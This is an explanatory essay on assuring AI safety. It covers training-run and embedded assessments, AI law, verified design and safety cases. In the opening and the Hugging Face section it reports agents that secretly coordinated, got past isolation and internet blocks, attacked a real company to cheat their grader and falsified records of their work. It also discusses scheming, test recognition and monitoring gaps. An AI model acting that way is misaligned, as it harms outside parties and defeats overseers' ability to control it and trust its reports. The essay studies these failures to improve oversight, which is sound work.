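Unlike SOUP, such as a faulty copy of Windows, AI agents can look for ways around a guard. Depp describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. When an agent looks for gaps in a guard, its failures concentrate on the cases that the guard misses, so a miss rate measured on accidental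 failures no longer applies.

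## Checking how a model was made as well as the model

When tests can't settle whether a digital controller is dependable, American nuclear plants also look at how its supplier develops it. Assessors could do the same for an AI model, gathering process evidence about how the system was made and by whom, as well as product evidence from the finished system. Gathering process evidence is a step between final inspection and redesign, much like the control charts Deming wanted factories to use to monitor production.

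Assessors of a language model could check records of its training data and rewards to see whether training ever rewarded the model for cheating. They could test successive checkpoints to find out when a bad habit appeared, and whether it went away or only became harder to detect. Logs of the developer's internal use could show how the model behaves on real work before customers get it. Assessors could also examine the developer's safety organisation to learn who reads the warnings and who has the power to stop a training run.

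Testing only the finished model can miss changes in its behavior during training. The released version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about being graded far less often than a late training checkpoint did. An outsider who tested only the released version would have had no reason to ask what had reduced this behavior.

### Harm before release

Most product safety rules assume that the danger starts when the public gets the product. A faulty brake line threatens hardly anyone until somebody drives the car on a public road. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that many proposed AI policies follow this pattern. Under these policies, a company builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work.

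Korzekwa objects that an AI system's good behaviour in testing may not carry over to real use. In one computer simulation of evolution, a researcher measured how fast each mutant copied itself in a separate test environment and removed the faster ones. The simulated organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there.

An AI system can also do harm while its developers are still training and testing it. A capable system may gain from influence outside its test environment, and might get out by exploiting a software flaw or manipulating an employee. If so, a rule that only verified systems may be released wouldn't prevent the harm. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can likewise cause a disaster without selling anything, which is why governments regulate how such laboratories work. Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules may help in combination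 with others, and doesn't propose a replacement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

This kind of harm was largely hypothetical in 2023, but it happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why the attack happened.

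Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents running alongside them, and set up a message board. They wanted to trick the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained some falsified records of what an agent had done.

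GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part with reduced safeguards. But most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first signs to training runs two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Training | An agent with an accidentally impossible task tried to get around its internet block and failed |
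| 12–13 May | Training | Agents began leaving notes for each other in a shared software repository |
| By 26 May | Research runs | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Testing | Agents took control of the repository and set off an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Testing | OpenAI took the repository offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing |
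| 8 July | Testing | Agents found a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Testing | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Response | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it with the attack |

The research model was trained when agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access, so it may have picked up the habit then.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its public release, and the model that led this attack was never going to be released publicly. Apollo Research did assess a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for deception and sabotage (listed under its *Scheming research*). That assessment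 is dated 9 July, when the agents were already using their new message board.

The argument is sound for tests before release, but it doesn't extend to all evaluations. OpenAI's hacking test was a behavioural evaluation, and it revealed what the agents would do, but they hacked a real company in the process.

OpenAI also had process evidence and failed to use it in time. Some staff saw warning signs in May and others in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise the message board existed or why it mattered. The company had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these hacking tests. Good records of training and testing would have made little difference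 unless they reached someone who understood them and could stop the work. An assessor therefore has to examine the organisation as well as its records.

### Assessing a training run

On 5 July, the day OpenAI took the repository offline, Apollo Research proposed in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders should examine training itself. The proposal is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. A scheming model can escape detection in its final tests only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody can work out its intentions from its reasoning. Earlier in training, it may be less careful or easier to read. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect at that stage, but thinks it likely.

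The proposal covers post-training and describes three levels of access.

| Assessment | What the evaluator sees | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and reasoning from saved versions of the model | A tendency that appears during training and later drops out of sight |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded deception, and whether one faulty dataset or many tasks caused it |
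| Process review | A log of what the developers noticed and how they responded | Whether they fixed a problem or only its visible signs |

The simplest checkpoint test needs little trust, because the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them and returns the results. Direct access to the checkpoints is more useful because the evaluator can investigate surprising results. Even then, a checkpoint test can't show whether the model behaved the same way on its real training tasks and was rewarded for it. Checking this requires the training data. Apollo Research suggests limiting how much data the developer has to reveal by choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the training between them.

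A process review is meant to find a problem that might not show up even in the complete training data. Suppose developers notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but if they do it every time alarming reasoning appears, they may teach the model to keep its reasoning presentable, even though nobody decided to do that. A log of their decisions would show how often they had intervened.

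Developers guard their training methods closely, and some secrets are easier to protect from evaluators than others. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves them. But an evaluator can memorise a design idea that fits in two sentences, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle such secrets. It also expects these assessments to cause little delay, because evaluators can work while training continues.

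A harder problem is that nobody knows which signs matter. Apollo Research says that no one has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. It is also unknown how many corrective interventions are too many. A training run changes the model at every step, so it has no equivalent of a control chart's limits. If an evaluator tracks 200 measures at each checkpoint and flags any result that would occur by chance one time in 100, each checkpoint will produce two false alarms on average. The evaluator has no records of past scheming models to help tell a real alarm from a false one.

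Some signs are worth investigating without a theory to explain them, though. If agents had been leaving notes for each other in a software repository, that would have been worth investigating in May, whatever the cause. Apollo Research has an interest in making training-run assessments standard practice, because it plans to carry them out itself. Even so, a developer could start with the simplest checkpoint tests at little risk.

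### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has access similar to an employee's, and usually works in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues, mostly at the research institute GovAI, want these evaluators to examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models remain aligned throughout development. The evaluators could question staff, read incident reports and test the live systems.

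METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The monitoring missed some helper agents completely, and changing a single setting could make an agent's work much less likely to be monitored. METR called the second flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone would not have found either flaw, because both were in the systems around it.

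METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies the same idea more broadly by assessing companies instead of individual models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists what evaluators should check if they are worried that a model might subvert its developers:

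- training didn't reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the developer would notice reasoning about it

Only the second of these is a conventional evaluation result. The third still depends on the monitoring, since a log with no recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught any that occurred.

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participating organisations. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use.

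The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower than the promise. The pilot is a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If it found a problem in a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, the public report would leave it out, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full version.

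NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to run the pilot voluntarily, but says the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. That seems fair, because a limited pilot can find serious faults, as METR's three weeks at Anthropic showed, but it can't support a claim about the parts of the company that the evaluators didn't see.

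Evaluators have difficulty staying independent when companies can withdraw their access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a critic of the voluntary arrangement who says evaluators "have to stay on their good side". More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. These conditions reduce the financial pressure, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be tactful.

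Embedding also makes secrets harder to protect, because an evaluator may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company computers and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, and point out that banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors. Developers may also fear that a court will order an evaluator to hand over damaging records. If embedding stays voluntary, companies can avoid this legal risk by refusing evaluators.

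The work can also be expensive and incomplete. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was supposed to take two days on site and took six. The investigators used AI to read most of the material, which cost about $400,000, and its work was often unreliable. They couldn't question the research model, and roughly 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Still, OpenAI said the incident had caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented another one could easily pay for itself.

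### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act requires process evidence most explicitly from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must run a quality management system with written procedures for design, data management, and testing before, during and after development. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

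For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to run evaluations, including adversarial testing, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Developers must also document how they trained the model and on what data. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply adds a commitment to use qualified independent evaluators. The Act therefore doesn't rely only on evidence about the finished model, but requiring developers to document the training process is weaker than requiring them to manage it.

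According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Such an audit could catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but a company could follow poor procedures and still produce an unsafe model.

The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't have covered the research model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing Korzekwa's concern. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the first notes between agents appeared on 12 May and the break-in began on 11 July, so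 the whole sequence could have happened between two reports.

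## Building safety into the design

An assessor who finds a weak development process still needs an example of a good one. Engineers who build flight controls and reactor protection systems follow a good process that begins long before anyone writes code. It gives them design-time assurance, which means grounds for confidence based on how they specified and built the system.

### Eight steps

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reduces the process to eight steps. Most of the examples below are about an aircraft's autopilot.

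| Step | What the engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe everything the system will deal with | The aircraft, the weather, the crew, and how often each sensor fails |
| 2. System requirements | State what effects the system should have | Keep the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Search for circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose pitches down without a command |
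| 4. Safety requirements | Limit what the system may do and how often it may fail | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that these limits deal with all the hazards | A new fire-suppression system could itself fail, so it needs an analysis too |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | Compare two sensors and hand over to the pilot if they disagree |
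| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and check it against the safety requirements | Code reviews, automated code analysis and tests |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue from the evidence that all this is enough | The argument for putting the aircraft into service |

The steps form a loop. If programmers find a new hazard during step 6, they report it to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may add a safety requirement and then validate the full set again.

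According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They attribute all the failures to engineers accepting safety requirements that didn't address some hazard. They presumably mean failures of engineered systems, since pilots and worn parts cause crashes too. The verification methods behind this record are fairly elementary and include very little mathematical proof. The methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to use them.

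Bloomfield and Rushby give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of one such sensor failing. A perfect check of the software against its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements allowed it to rely on that sensor.

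This complicates Deming's advice to build quality in from the start, because designers can also build in faults. It is also why better verification alone may not make AI safe. Aviation's remaining accidents come from bad requirements partly because its verification is so good. AI developers have trouble with both requirements and verification. Nobody knows in detail how a trained model works, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, which makes steps 1 to 5 difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies that build particular applications have to do those first five steps.

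### A compiler with a proof

An experiment with ordinary software shows how much a proof can add. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

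However, CompCert's mistakes were all outside the proof. Some were in the unverified stage that first reads the program. Others arose because the proof relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the proved stages, where other compilers had many. After CompCert's makers fixed the other faults, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.

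This is strong evidence that a proof can remove a whole class of faults. It also shows the value of random testing, which found the mistake in the processor description. But a compiler suits proof unusually well because its specification is clear. The translated program must do what the original did.

### One action in Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts for giving AI systems safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

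One example is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Suppose it proposes to approve an order. The world model has to predict how likely it is that someone could use the ordered sequence to make a pathogen. Biologists are uncertain, so the world model contains three rival theories, which put the chance at one in 5 million, one in 2 million and one in 200,000.

The specification says that the laboratory may make a sequence only if this chance is below one in a million under every theory. The verifier calculates an upper limit for each theory, finds that one of them breaks the rule, and blocks the order. If all three had satisfied the rule, the verifier would have issued a certificate, and a regulator could have checked the theories, the rule and the calculation. (The numbers here are invented.)

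Nobody needs to understand the AI that proposed the approval, because the safety claim depends on the other parts. The verifier is like a guard in this respect, but it checks an answer's predicted consequences, while an ordinary filter checks its contents. A filter that looks for names and account numbers can't detect that "much lower than usual" suggests an empty house, but a verifier using a world model that included burglars could.

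Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale, with higher levels for methods that would provide more safety if they worked.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges' general impressions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every situation |
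| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven limit on the failure rate, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Most of today's evaluations are at the low end of the 0-to-10 verifier scale. A standard set of tests is at level 2 and automated red-teaming is at level 4, while a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. Undecidability doesn't rule out such a guarantee, since designers can choose a system that is easy to check.

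### Writing down what counts as harm

The DNA example works because biologists can say fairly precisely what they want to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be much harder to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what happens next, so the world model would need enormous detail. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but an AI optimised to satisfy the substitute may do so without preventing the harm.

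Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. This is only partly convincing, because developers can train a model on people's ratings of individual answers without defining a good answer. This method produces a useful assistant but no proof that it is safe.

Their other replies are better. AI can help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two draft rules conflict so that people can choose the result they want. A rule for a whole system can also be easier to write than a rule for one of its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Some valuable rules are already simple, such as the rule that a DNA synthesiser must never produce certain known pathogens.

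### Trusting the world model

If the world model is wrong, a valid proof may be of little use for predicting what will happen. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, discuss a car's automatic emergency brake. Its engineers can define a set of safe states and try to prove that braking always keeps the car within it. But the car drives in an "open context", where nobody can describe every possible set of conditions in advance. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the proof is still correct, but only for the situation the engineers described.

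Machine learning could produce more detailed world models than people can write by hand. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make such a model safe. An error in an observation or in the model's memory can spread into its decisions and survive later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that engineers can analyse formally. It cites early research in which researchers can measure the error of a simplified model.

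Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps.

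Someone still has to find out what ε is. If the only way is to compare the world model's predictions with what happens, the 3/p rule applies again, and the predictions must come from situations like those in real use. In that case, the proof replaces testing the AI with testing the world model. This is still a gain if the world model is simpler than the AI, or if most of it comes from well-established physics.

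Another reply is that an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably only in a world that is predictable enough to model. That may be true, but the model might be as hard for people to understand as the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may involve a trade-off between accuracy and readability. An AI can also do serious damage by accident, without any plan.

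They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, so a regulator can dispute them.

### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby treat Guaranteed Safe AI as an exception among current safety proposals, most of which offer only weak methods such as red-teaming and fine-tuning. But they find only three of their eight steps in it: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. They consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case the most important and failure-prone steps, and they want each addressed explicitly, even if the proposal includes them implicitly.

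The 737 MAX supports this objection, since a verifier could have proved that MCAS obeyed its requirements. As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide which risks are acceptable, and they expect regulators to challenge a developer's written assumptions. This would help catch a bad requirement if someone notices it, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. They discuss engineers' methods for finding hazards mainly as a related field.

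### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds tools of this kind. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as electricity supply. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

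The programme has since changed substantially. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for it. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills soon anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also says that its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved false.

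ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its main goal is now to prove that AI-written software is correct, rather than that an AI's actions are safe. This is less ambitious but more likely to succeed, because software often has an exact specification, as CompCert did. Proofs used to take far too much work for large programs, but AI could change that. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests. An AI can write code that passes every test and fails elsewhere, but the checker accepts only a proof that covers all cases.

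An AI could still satisfy a badly written specification. Ammann recognises this, and says that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. This partly addresses the lack of validation that Bloomfield and Rushby found. Such tools might one day help to certify the rule that controls which records a billing assistant can open, but not the advice the assistant gives.

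### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who contributed to the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, also leads research on a different design, called Scientist AI. Guaranteed Safe AI checks what an AI proposes to do, whatever its aims, whereas Bengio wants to train Scientist AI to have no aims of its own. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to his non-profit, LawZero (2026).

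Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that current training can give a model goals that nobody specified. The model learns to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It differs from an ordinary language model in several ways:

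- **Its training data separates claims from facts.** If a web page says that an AI should resist being switched off, the data records that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as observed facts.
- **It has to explain claims.** One possible explanation of why someone wrote X is that X is true, and the Predictor must estimate how likely that is. It therefore learns to judge whether X is true as well as what people say about X.
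- **Training ignores the effects of its answers.** Developers may not reward the Predictor, or choose between checkpoints, according to what its answers cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

Before the system releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system that limits the rise to 1 would withhold the answer.

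This safeguard fails if the Predictor systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

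They expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require large or repeated errors in the Predictor's judgements. To cause such harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way, often across many questions, and very few possible Predictors would do that by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

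One objection is that a goal might still arise inside the network by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to show up in the Predictor's stated explanations or cause a pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so this problem is only partly solved.

Checking C by experiment would be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous Predictor, researchers would need about 3,000 runs, none of which produced one. They would also need tests that could recognise a dangerous Predictor, and those tests would have the usual difficulties of evals. Cheaper experiments on small models could test individual assumptions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions and says that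 its argument is not an absolute guarantee.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the Predictor, and it doesn't settle whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The paper states what the system for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method. Introducing an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin reports Bengio's view that the design can be extended to capable agents without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. No one has built a competitive version yet, so both sides are mostly arguing from theory.

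### Changing what a model learns

Developers can make training safer without a new design, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering material related to biological weapons out of the text used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

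The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. That resistance is valuable for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit.

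Filtering training data is suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It wouldn't work against deception, because a model can learn how to mislead people from almost any large collection of human writing.

Anthropic has tried to make models behave well by teaching them the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

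Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test, which improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits. This resembles Deming's distinction between repairing defective items and improving the process that made them. In this experiment, the difference was visible only in the audits, because both kinds of training improved the test score.

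Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much further than other training. So a developer can't assume that training will carry over to new situations just because the method sounds sensible. Unlike the image classifiers that researchers trained to be easier to verify, these models have no proof about their behaviour, so the developer has to test them in situations far from the training examples.

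### Looking for hazards systematically

A developer who filters data has to decide which subjects are dangerous, and someone who writes a safety specification has to decide what to forbid. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for finding hazards.

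Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways. Analysts use it to look for harm that arises from how people and machines control each other, even when no part has broken. The method has four stages, which an electricity company could apply to its billing assistant as follows.

1. **List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them.** One loss is a burglary, and the hazard is that an outsider can learn when a house is empty.
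2. **Draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control.** A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Here, the login service controls which records the assistant may open.
3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** The table below does this for the command that gives the assistant access to a household's records.
4. **Work out how each unsafe command could come about.** For example, the login service may not know that a customer has moved because another department records changes of address.

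| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | A customer can't get an urgent warning about an unpaid bill |
| It comes when it shouldn't | A former partner who still knows the password gets access |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The records open before the password check has finished |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A former tenant can still see how much electricity the new tenants use |

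The last example shows a gap in the company's permission rule. Limiting the assistant to the signed-in customer's records protects a household only if the company knows who lives there. An analyst can find this gap without knowing anything about the language model.

Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but it comes from one company's account of a pilot study. Mylius also applied STPA to an AI system and identified causes of harm that a less structured search might miss. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether STPA finds more hazards than an ordinary expert workshop.

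STPA doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, and it can't prove that the list is complete. Analysts may overlook a loss at the first stage or leave a controller out of the drawing. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the work as systems grow, which would save experts' time. But a model might overlook the same hazards as a similar model it is analysing.

Nobody can diagram every system that customers will build around a general-purpose model, but the developer can still analyse its own monitoring, filters and emergency procedures. That analysis could cover flaws like those METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

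### Testing what a design assumes

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding terms require teams that prove systems correct to state which kinds of attack their proofs cover. A separate red team then attacks each verified system. According to Ammann, verified software in an earlier American military programme, HACMS, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. When an attack on a proved component succeeds, it usually points to something that the proof omitted or assumed.

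| Method | What it offers before testing | What testers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | A proof that the program meets its specification | Whether the unproved parts work and the assumptions about hardware and attackers are right |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A limit on harm according to a world model | Whether the world model matches reality |
| Scientist AI | An argument that training rarely produces hidden goals | Whether its assumptions hold and its estimates of harm are accurate |
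| Data filtering | A reason to expect that the model lacks certain knowledge | What it can do after fine-tuning or with documents supplied |
| Training on reasons | A reason to expect good conduct in new situations | How it behaves in situations unlike its training |
| STPA | A list of ways in which control could fail | Whether the safeguards work in those cases |

How much a safety claim depends on these tests varies a great deal. Testers of verified software can concentrate on a few written assumptions. With data filtering or training on reasons, almost the whole claim depends on behavioural evaluation, so rare failures, missing situations and models that recognise tests can make clean results misleading here too.

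Engineers can also keep checking assumptions after release. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching the AI off if they appear. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so the car also needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a stop. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. With a shorter period, the verifier has fewer steps to cover and the world has less time to change in ways the model doesn't capture.

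## Safety cases: combining the evidence in one argument

A developer may have millions of test results, a few findings about a model's internals, records of its training and a proof about one of the guards around it. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence shows that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers do this in the assurance case, the last of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps. When it concerns safety, they usually call it a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

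Safety cases first came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. British regulators who use them set a goal and leave each operator to argue how its plant meets it, instead of prescribing the same measures for everyone. This flexibility suits AI, which has no established safety standard.

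### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The electricity company could write a safety case for its billing assistant. The table uses claims, arguments and evidence, the three categories that Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). It adds a defeater, a reason the argument might fail.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant reveals another customer's details in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations on the company's website |
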